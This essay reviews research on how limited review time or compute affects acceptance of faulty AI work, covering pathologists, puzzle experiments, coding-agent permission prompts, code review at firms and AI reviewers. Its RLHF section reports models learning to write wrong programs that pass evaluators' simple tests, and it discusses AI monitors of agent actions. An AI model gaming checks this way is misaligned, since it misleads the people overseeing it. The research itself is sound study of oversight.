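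Feedback on their own mistakes seems to affect people's judgments a great deal. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 users of a labelling platform judged images with no time limit, and 20% of the images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in test images and told users the correct answer to each. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, rather than 20%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the non-test images but raised more false alarms.

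Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward reporting nothing in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because the accurate feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI output seldom learn so quickly what they missed, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead begin to count borderline cases as real ones. A programmer who hasn't seen a serious bug for weeks might start rejecting code over minor issues, which would lower her approval rate without helping her catch more defects.

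Planted defects are a promising but narrow remedy. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added known targets to a search task and told people afterwards whether they had found them. People then missed fewer of the rare targets, but the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A team that plants only security holes in its code reviews shouldn't expect its reviewers to become much better at noticing a wrong calculation.

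## Do people accept more faulty AI output when they have less time?

People sometimes accept more faulty AI output when they have less time. In experiments where they see an AI's answer before forming their own, people tend to follow it more closely when they are short of time, even when it is wrong. People who have already settled on an answer may instead stick to it. In most of this research, the AI gives advice, such as a suggested diagnosis, and the person still has to give an answer. A reviewer of finished AI work can simply approve it, and few experiments on this kind of review have varied the time allowed.

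### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from an AI that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

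An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level a common DNA test requires. Time pressure did not change how often the experts gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. They did so in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it.

It did increase the weight they gave to the AI's figure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate, their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). If an expert's first estimate was 10% and the AI's was 30%, that increase would raise the expert's final answer from 19.6% to 20.8%. A shift this small would seldom move an answer across the 25% line.

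Rosbach and colleagues also suggest that time pressure made the errors more severe. When wrong advice prevailed, the experts' answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each group had only 19 cases, and the size of the errors varied widely. The difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

The false approval rate, meaning the share of wrong AI advice that the experts accepted, must have been higher than 7% (19 cases in 280), because the 280 assessments include many in which the AI was right. Some experts might also have changed their minds after two weeks even without AI advice, and no comparison group repeated the task unaided.

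Relying on the AI was often sensible. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI's help, their average error under the countdown was 12.2 points, lower than when they worked alone with no countdown. Part of that improvement could come from seeing the images a second time.

### Logic puzzles against the clock

An older study, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger effect, but only in the second of its two experiments. Online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by working through a list of rules about symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw its recommendation at the start, some saw it only after giving their own answer,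 and some had no AI.

The researchers created time pressure with an on-screen timer showing a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. This was an expectation, like a patent examiner's hours, and participants could continue after the timer ran out.

In the table, "poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, with half a point for an inferior medicine. Standard errors are in brackets.

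| | Experiment 1, no timer | Experiment 1, timer | Experiment 2, no timer | Experiment 2, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with poor advice, AI first | 0.51 (0.05) | 0.56 (0.05) | 0.41 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.04) |
| Accuracy, AI first | 0.74 (0.02) | 0.72 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.01) |
| Seconds per puzzle, AI first | 48 (4) | 39 (3) | 76 (6) | 41 (2) |
| Accuracy, no AI | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.59 (0.04) | 0.66 (0.06) | 0.51 (0.03) |

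The first experiment had 159 participants, who alternated between working with and without the timer. Its differences are too small to mean much on their own. Agreement with poor advice rose by 5 percentage points under the timer, but a within-person test gave p = 0.13, and the result is consistent with anything from no effect to an increase of about 10 points. Accuracy fell by 0.02, which is no larger than the standard error of either figure. Accuracy without AI was nearly the same in both timing conditions (0.58 and 0.59), but with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05, time pressure could still have lowered it by several points.

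The design also blurred the comparison between timed and untimed work, because people who had worked with the timer kept up much the same pace after it disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with a timer or without one.

This time, agreement with poor advice rose by 18 points when the AI's recommendation came first (p = 0.008). Based on the standard errors, the true increase was roughly 7 to 29 points. The accuracy of people without AI also fell under time pressure, from 0.66 to 0.51.

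The two experiments' results are closer once adjusted for how much the timer reduced the time people spent. When the AI's advice came first, that reduction was 19% in the first experiment and 46% in the second. For each 10% cut in time spent, agreement with poor advice rose by about 2.5 points in the first experiment and 3.1 in the second. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 3 points per 10% found for patents, because the patent figure relates all approvals to the hours allotted, while the puzzle figures relate agreement with poor advice to the seconds people used. Each experiment had only two time conditions, so neither can show the shape of the relationship between time and agreement.

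In the second experiment, when people saw the AI's advice first, accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, even though agreement with poor recommendations rose by 18 percentage points. The drop was small because only about 40% of the recommendations were poor, so the rise affected about 7% of all puzzles, and an inferior medicine still earned half a point. A manager who tracked overall accuracy might hardly notice that people had become much less likely to resist poor advice.

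### When haste makes people ignore the AI

Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems to offer some protection. Among participants who did this in the second experiment, agreement with poor advice rose from 36% to 44% under time pressure, an increase that could be due to chance. But they also took longer, spending 55 seconds per puzzle under pressure, compared with 41 for those who saw the advice first.

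Answering before seeing the AI's advice may help some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they agreed with poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who agreed more often scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a team could save the slower answer-first procedure for difficult items and for reviewers who tend to defer to the AI.

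Having less time can even make people rely less on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, describes an earlier experiment in which people made a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues also discuss, people instead saw the AI's suggestion at the start, and extra time helped them move away from it.

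Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to one's first answer, could explain both results. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, and hurried people stop adjusting sooner. In most reviews of AI work, the AI's answer comes first, because the code or report is finished before the review starts. The experiments that gave advice at the start are therefore the better guide to review, although time pressure didn't increase people's reliance on an automated warning in the luggage-screening experiment.

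More time doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were more likely to reject wrong AI advice, but also more likely to reject correct advice. The researchers measured decision times but didn't assign them, so people may have taken longer because they already doubted the advice. Participants with more at stake took longer, yet still tended to follow wrong advice more often.

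### Evaluators with a few minutes per answer

Short time budgets also matter when people's judgments help train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters regularly overlook a certain kind of mistake, the training can favour answers that contain it.

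In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affected people's ability to spot a model's wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The evaluators saw work from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which.

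| Task | False approval rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' answers hardly became more accurate, so most of the rise did not reflect better answers.

The programming task shows most clearly how this happened. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model during training for programs that passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's incorrect programs often passed all of the evaluators' own tests. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to depend more on testing.

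The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the untrained model's, and writing slightly more tests. In the search model, the time t stayed about the same while the rate of finding defects, k, fell. If the formula held here, they would have needed about 65% more time to bring the false approval rate back to 30%. That estimate is probably too low, because someone who keeps running simple tests may never find a defect that only a harder test would reveal.

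Everyone in the study who judged the same task had the same amount of time. The study therefore shows how training can exploit the limits of a quick check, but not how acceptance of faulty output changes with the time available. To measure that, Wen and colleagues would have had to give evaluators different time limits, such as three, ten and thirty minutes, for the same answers. The question-answering results also don't show that hurried feedback caused the problem, since one of the two reward models learned from people who had no time limit.

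### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found serious problems. It cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. Training could therefore reward arguments that sounded right, but it had almost no way to reward correctness.

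When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had stayed near 50%. However, they reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The software had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

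In a reply included in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long text. That fairly describes some hurried reviewers, but a reward model that never sees the passage resembles a reviewer who checks nothing. The original paper didn't mention that the passage was withheld.

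The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models better at misleading people, but it casts much less doubt on the measurements of how evaluators performed. Given the same three minutes, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers from one model and 65% from another. A time budget that works well for one model's output may therefore be too short for the next model's, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

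### Permission requests from coding agents

Users of coding agents often decide much faster than these evaluators when an agent asks for permission to act. Anthropic's approval rates of 93% and then 97% for such requests don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe.

An AI reviewer at OpenAI has an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks actions OpenAI's coding agent tries to take outside a restricted workspace. The AI reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests within the company. In tests with artificial examples of an agent overstepping its instructions, it refused 90.3%. If it caught the same share of dangerous requests in real use, at most about 1% of real requests were dangerous, so even a perfect reviewer would have approved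 about 99%.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans contain more to disagree with, and rejecting one before work starts wastes little work. Users may also pay closer attention to plans, or plans may need changes more often.

The test with planted commands is better evidence of poor checking than the 97%. Anthropic found that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their attention may have faded, or they may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing dozens of them. Testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late results may include more careless testers. Anthropic didn't randomly vary how long testers had to decide, so the decline doesn't show how more time would have affected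 their decisions.

Experienced users skip manual approval more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic usage data showing that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Some of their checking has moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in, which approval rates don't measure.

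People's accounts suggest that many permission requests get little attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read these requests carefully. The true share may be lower, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

But more time would help only if the prompt contained enough information for a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, so they never looked at a prompt. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script, so users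 with more time still wouldn't know what it does unless they opened the script.

It is also unclear whether people who check an agent's code carefully are equally careful about its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied code review and action approval separately, although the same developer often does both during one task. An agent can delete a file or send data elsewhere without leaving any sign in the finished code, so careful code review wouldn't make up for careless approval of actions.

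### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly varied how long people had to decide whether to approve realistic AI work with known defects. Swaroop and colleagues varied the time but used puzzles. Wen and colleagues used answers and programs from real models but kept the time limit fixed. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in realistic sessions and let testers decide at their own pace.

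A direct test could have programmers review AI-written pull requests, some with defects known to the researchers. The researchers would randomly assign each programmer a budget of, say, 3, 10, 30 or 60 minutes per request. Comparing four budgets would show whether the false approval rate rises steadily as time falls or climbs sharply below some point. Each programmer should keep the same budget throughout, since the puzzle experiment found that people who have had to hurry may keep hurrying.

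The researchers would need to record the time each programmer actually spent, the false approval rate, and the share of sound work accepted. They should also include work from at least two models, because evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues found one model's mistakes much harder to spot than another's.

The amount of reviewing required may be one reason nobody has done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false approval rate from 40% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 reviews of defective items at each of the two time budgets. If one item in ten is defective, that means nearly 4,000 reviews per budget, or almost 1,000 hours at 15 minutes per review. They would need even more reviews if each programmer reviews many items, because the same person's decisions tend to be similar.

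Making half of the items defective would cut the work by four fifths, but people search differently when defects are common. A company whose programmers already review thousands of AI-written changes could keep defects rare with less extra work. It would randomly assign time budgets to its normal reviews, plant a few defects among the real changes, and make sure none of the planted defects reached its product.

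## What happened to approvals when AI multiplied the code to be reviewed?

At a software company where the number of pull requests tripled, the share that developers merged fell slightly, whereas the patent studies would lead us to expect a rise. However, far more changes went through without a human comment or without any human review. Across several hundred other firms, reviews took longer and more code needed revision. It is harder to tell whether more defects got through, because the usual records don't show this well.

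### How a pull request uses up time

When a programmer opens a pull request, she or a software tool chooses one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the changed lines, comment on particular ones and wait for her to answer or revise. This can repeat several times before someone merges the change or closes the request. A reviewer can also approve without commenting.

Developers have never had much time for code review. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites earlier estimates of 3.2 hours a week at Google and a self-reported 6.4 hours among open-source developers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers in the summer of 2026, and the median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours. That doesn't prove that review time has grown, because the survey went only to people who had recently commented on code.

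When AI tools produce more code, a team can spend more hours on review, let changes wait longer, review each one more briefly, or merge some without human review. The extra code may also create further work. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes a team whose review queue grows because defects in the new code later require bug fixes, which also need review.

### One company's tripled output

In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied set a target of doubling merged pull requests within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The number of people reviewing was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each roughly doubled.

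The company coped mainly by shifting code review from people to AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These are shares of a much larger total, so the table converts them into counts. It starts from 100 pull requests in the earlier period and uses the published percentages, which are rounded and may cover slightly different months.

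| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of human reviews with comments grew at roughly the same rate as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month. But nearly nine tenths of the additional pull requests got either an approval without comments or no human review.

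On these figures, each reviewer reviewed roughly 60% more pull requests than before. If reviewers' hours didn't change, the time per pull request fell by about 37%. The patent estimates of 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points for each 10% cut in review time would imply a rise in approvals of about 7 to 18 points. The merge rate began at 91%, so it could have risen by 9 points at most, but it fell to 85%.

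This is evidence against the idea that the patent pattern simply carries over to code, but it is weaker than it looks because the merge rate isn't the approval rate. Authors sometimes withdraw their own pull requests, and may do so more often when AI lets them try out a design quickly. Suppose reviewers at first approve 91 of 100 pull requests and authors withdraw none. Later, authors withdraw 10 of 100 and reviewers approve 85 of the remaining 90. The merge rate falls from 91% to 85% even though the approval rate rises from 91% to 94%.

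The merge rate also includes changes that no person judged, because late in the period the company began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

Silent approvals are also ambiguous, since a reviewer might write nothing because she barely looked or because the AI reviewer had already made her points. He and colleagues at least separated human comments from bot comments. Bots wrote about half of all comments at this company, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that bot comments can make review seem more thorough than it is.

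### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, which helps firms track their engineers' work. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools with changes over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. In the August version of their paper, which covers 718 firms, adopting coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and the lines of code by 30%. Completed tasks rose by 12% at most. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

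A November version of one paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that after a firm in the study adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, and comments per change by 38.6%. Woodruff had recently written that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

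Chen and Stratton estimate, according to Woodruff, that firms' coding labour fell by 22.7% and their review labour rose by 43.4%. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and lines of code by 44%, so review labour rose by about 6% per pull request and stayed about the same per line. If these estimates are right, the average firm didn't cut its review time budget, and the patent studies would give no reason to expect more approvals there.

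Woodruff also reports that "active review" took 58.5% longer, but that time presumably includes the hours a reviewer spends waiting for the author to revise. If it were all working time, the longer reviews and the additional pull requests would together have more than doubled the total work of reviewing, far above the 43.4% estimate.

Reviewers can send back more code and still miss a larger share of the defects if the code gets worse, so the increase in revisions does not necessarily contradict the idea that busy reviewers approve code without careful review. Suppose that 20 of 100 pull requests are defective and reviewers send back 60% of those, or 12. If AI raises the number of defective ones to 40 and reviewers now catch only half, they send back 20. Requests for revision rise by two thirds, but reviewers also approve 20 defective changes instead of 8. Woodruff says that the quality of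 submitted code falls in Chen and Stratton's own model, so this possibility is realistic.

Sending code back may also have become easier. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 31% of developers said that authors now take comments on their code less personally, and 12% disagreed. Some interviewees felt freer to raise small points because authors often use an AI agent to respond and make the changes. A patent examiner, by contrast, still has to build a legal case to reject a claim.

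The two studies' results may differ because the volume of code grew by different amounts. Reviewers may be able to handle a third more pull requests if they spend less time coding, but they could hardly handle three times as many. The company that He and colleagues studied also had a public target for merged pull requests and no limit on spending on AI tools. The firms in the larger study pay to monitor their engineering, and Woodruff suspects that they are more disciplined than most.

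These firms will have a strong incentive to speed up review. Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff reports it, projects that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace and by 341.4% if review accelerates as fast as coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) likewise found that the gains from AI coding tools shrink at the human stages before release. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so firms can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other.

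### Changes merged without human review

Many AI-written changes to public code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, show no sign of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. AI agents were the only reviewers on another 7,625. People took part in the recorded reviews of 5,350, about 16% of the total, although maintainers (the people responsible for a project) may have read others without commenting.

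A few very active accounts can also distort the totals. Bodkin and colleagues examined public repositories for AI research and development, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that weren't AI-written. People reviewed a smaller share of the AI-written ones, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. Much of the gap seems to have come from "fleet operators", accounts that use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the fleet operators' pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%.

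A hypothetical project shows how much weighting can matter. Suppose one fleet operator submits 900 pull requests and 100 other people submit one each. If reviewers look at 30% of the operator's requests and 80% of everyone else's, the overall review rate is 35%, but the average across contributors is almost 80%. The overall rate is the better measure of how much code goes unreviewed, while the average is closer to how reviewers treat a typical contributor.

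Where people did review the code, they wrote about half as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention, but larger pull requests could produce much of the same decline. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If the number of comments on each pull request stayed the same, that growth alone would cut comments per line by about 43%. Reviewers might therefore be spending as long on each pull request as they did before.

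*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) provides the closest match to the patent pattern. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after AI agents arrived, and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But reviews by 228 developers in repositories without agents changed in the same way, and Awan concludes that the agents probably weren't the cause.

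That comparison is a valuable check on purely before-and-after studies. It doesn't entirely rule out AI as a cause, since developers in the comparison group could have used AI assistants to write code they submitted under their own names. If AI was increasing the volume of code everywhere, reviewers in both groups would have been hurried, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would hide the effect.

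### Does an AI reviewer save people time?

An AI reviewer could save people time by finding simple faults before they look at the code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees who trusted AI to deal with many of the smaller defects reported worrying less about them. But 56% of developers said they now spend more effort checking whether a pull request solves the right problem, which may use up any time saved.

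The survey had 2,590 usable responses from a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. Developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. The tools may still have helped, because the developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try them. The response rate was only 9%, and people struggling with review may have been keener to answer.

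AI reviewers can add to people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Afterwards, maintainers handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, which together imply about 25% more comments. The number of pull requests from people rose sharply in the first month and then fell back, while the number from bots kept growing.

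Some of those comments presumably helped maintainers find faults they would otherwise have missed. How long maintainers spent on each comment isn't known, so the 25% can't be converted into hours. On GitHub more generally, reviews that involve AI agents tend to reach a decision sooner but aren't consistently better.

AI reviewers often check the work of other AI systems. Kerner (2026), *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey in which 47% of respondents said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If it is even roughly right, the time budget for reviewing much new code is now partly a compute budget, and AI reviewers may respond to a smaller budget quite differently from people.

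### Do reviewers reject AI-written code more often?

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects on GitHub accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests, and that review times were similar to those for human work. Agent-written pull requests are generally accepted somewhat less often than human ones, though. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a comparison that found this gap within the same popular repositories. Another comparison found it for pull requests written with the coding agent Claude Code, even against human work by the same authors in the same projects.

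He and colleagues found no clear gap in merge rates between AI-written and other pull requests at the company they studied. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for the size of the change. The merge rate was about one percentage point higher for the AI-written ones, a difference that chance could explain.

The raw gap between agents' and people's merge rates is hard to interpret because developers don't give agents a random selection of tasks. Suppose that reviewers merge 95% of small fixes and 75% of new features, whoever wrote them. If three quarters of the agents' pull requests are features and only a quarter of the people's are, reviewers will merge 80% of the agents' work and 90% of the people's, even though they treat both alike.

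Selection can also raise the agents' acceptance rates. A developer may discard several poor attempts and submit only the one that works, so the rate describes the agent's output after a person has filtered it. Two of these studies compared work by the same author, which removes differences between people but not between the tasks they keep and the ones they delegate.

Labels can also be wrong, because a developer can submit an agent's work from her own account and reviewers may not know. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, asked the company's two engineers whether they could spot such changes. If many agent-written changes are labeled as human, the measured gap between the two is smaller than the real one.

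A rejection doesn't always mean that a reviewer found something wrong. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which people labelled the reasons for rejected agent-written pull requests. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the automated build or tests failed. Another study it cites found that most rejected requests had no comments on specific lines.

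A patent examiner who runs out of time grants the application by default, whereas an open-source maintainer can leave a stranger's pull request unanswered until someone closes it. Because of this abandonment, a shortage of review time could lower the acceptance rate of AI-written code in open source, even if maintainers are too lenient with the changes they do review.

AI-written code may also need more discussion before a decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than human-written code. A study by He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Reviewers may have examined them more closely or had longer queues.

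### Did more defects get through?

He and colleagues found no sign that developers were undoing more changes, as they should have had to if hurried reviewers had let many more serious defects through. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests by the end of their study, and a developer's share of reverts didn't rise after she started using AI. In Chen and Stratton's November version, according to Woodruff, the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly either.

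These results suggest that a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely, at least in the short run, but they don't rule out a gradual rise in harder-to-notice defects. A revert happens only when someone spots a fault, traces it to a change and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing it. A security hole that nobody has exploited produces neither a revert nor a bug report.

The increase in bug fixes is a little more worrying. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, developers' use of AI had multiplied their bug-fix pull requests by 2.6 and all their pull requests by 1.8, so bug fixes had become a larger share of the work. Developers might have been repairing defects in the new code, or they might have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. It isn't possible to tell which from the data.

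Another check favours the harmless explanation. In both the 7 and the 14 days after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But this check misses defects that surfaced later or that a colleague fixed, and it doesn't show whether the fix concerned the same part of the code.

Steady reverts also don't show whether human review stayed effective. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, and they may have caught defects that hurried people would have let through. If so, the human reviewers' false approval rate could have risen while the rate for the whole process stayed the same. To find out, researchers would need to know which defects were still in the code when a person reviewed it.

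The most important missing measurement is the time each reviewer spends. No study has yet recorded how many minutes a person spent on each pull request and linked that time to the defects the review missed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares how often merged changes by agents and by people introduced bugs, and how long each took to merge, but time to merge includes nights, time in the queue and revisions.

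## Do AI reviewers approve more when given less computation?

AI reviewers let more faulty work through when a small budget stops them from looking things up. When they already have the information they need, extra reasoning matters less, and for some models it mainly stops them from rejecting sound work. An AI reviewer with too little computation may therefore approve fewer items than it should, whereas patent examiners with less time approved more.

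### What is the budget?

For an AI reviewer, the closest equivalent to minutes of thought is the length of its reasoning, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Developers usually choose an effort level, such as low or high, and the number of tokens can vary from item to item. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and 10,400 at high effort, which raised the cost from about 3.5 to 14 cents.

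A budget can also limit tool calls, such as opening a file or looking up a figure, or the number of passes over each item. All of these cost money, so an organisation may instead cap the spending per item. Software logs every tool call, so researchers can measure tool use far more exactly than a person's attention.

AI reviewers don't tire, and if each item gets a new session, the fiftieth review is like the first. By contrast, the people who tested Claude Code's permission prompts blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. An organisation can also run many copies of an AI reviewer at once, so a longer queue needn't shrink the budget per item if the organisation can pay for them.

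Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, though. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated that votes correlate at 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of MiniMax models. If n votes have a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent votes:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent votes. With a correlation of 0.7, they are worth about 1.3.

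### Limiting what the reviewer can look up

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) is the most direct test of an imposed budget. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs drafted by Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups.

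Lijo fixed an AI reviewer's number of lookups at zero, one, three or nine and used 25 faulty drafts for each setting. The false approval rate was 100% with no lookups, 68% with one, 52% with three and 0% with nine, so a smaller budget led this reviewer to pass more faulty work.

The exponential search formula fitted these results somewhat better than a straight line, but not closely. It predicts that three lookups would catch about 62% of the errors, but the reviewer caught 48%. The formula also assumes that some chance of a miss always remains, even though a search through nine figures eventually ends.

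The reviewer chose its lookups fairly well. A single lookup landed on the faulty line 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. Some of the planted errors probably made this easier, because a figure copied from another company appeared twice in the brief. Across budgets of one to nine lookups, the reviewer caught 89% of the copied figures and 44 to 67% of the other kinds of error.

### Telling the reviewer that errors are rare

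In a separate experiment, Lijo let the same reviewer make as many lookups as it chose, but varied the error rate that the prompt gave for the drafter. Of the 40 drafts, 12 had a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer made at least one lookup for every draft and corrected all 12 errors. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made no lookups for 29 of the drafts and approved 9 of the 12 that had a wrong figure, a false approval rate of 75%. Those 9 were 22.5% of all the drafts.

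Expected quality affected how much effort the reviewer made. Its budget was the same in both conditions, because it could have made all nine lookups at the same price in either one.

The time values in the prompt help explain the reviewer's choice. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours, so a full check counted as 27 minutes. With an error rate of 3%, skipping the check would lose only 18 minutes on average (3% of 600 minutes), but with the true rate of 30% it would lose 180. Given the false 3% rate, the reviewer did roughly what its instructions recommended.

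Lijo's reviewer showed no sign of demanding more evidence before reporting an error, which people do when defects are rare. Across all versions of this experiment, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing it. All 16 missed errors came from reviews where it never looked at such a line.

A warning in the prompt hardly helped. In a third group of 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

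When Lijo gave the reviewer accurate error rates, it nearly always checked either every line or none. At a rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. A small change in the stated rate could therefore switch checking on or off. Lijo tested only one reviewer model, and checking might change more gradually if the prompt didn't state explicit prices.

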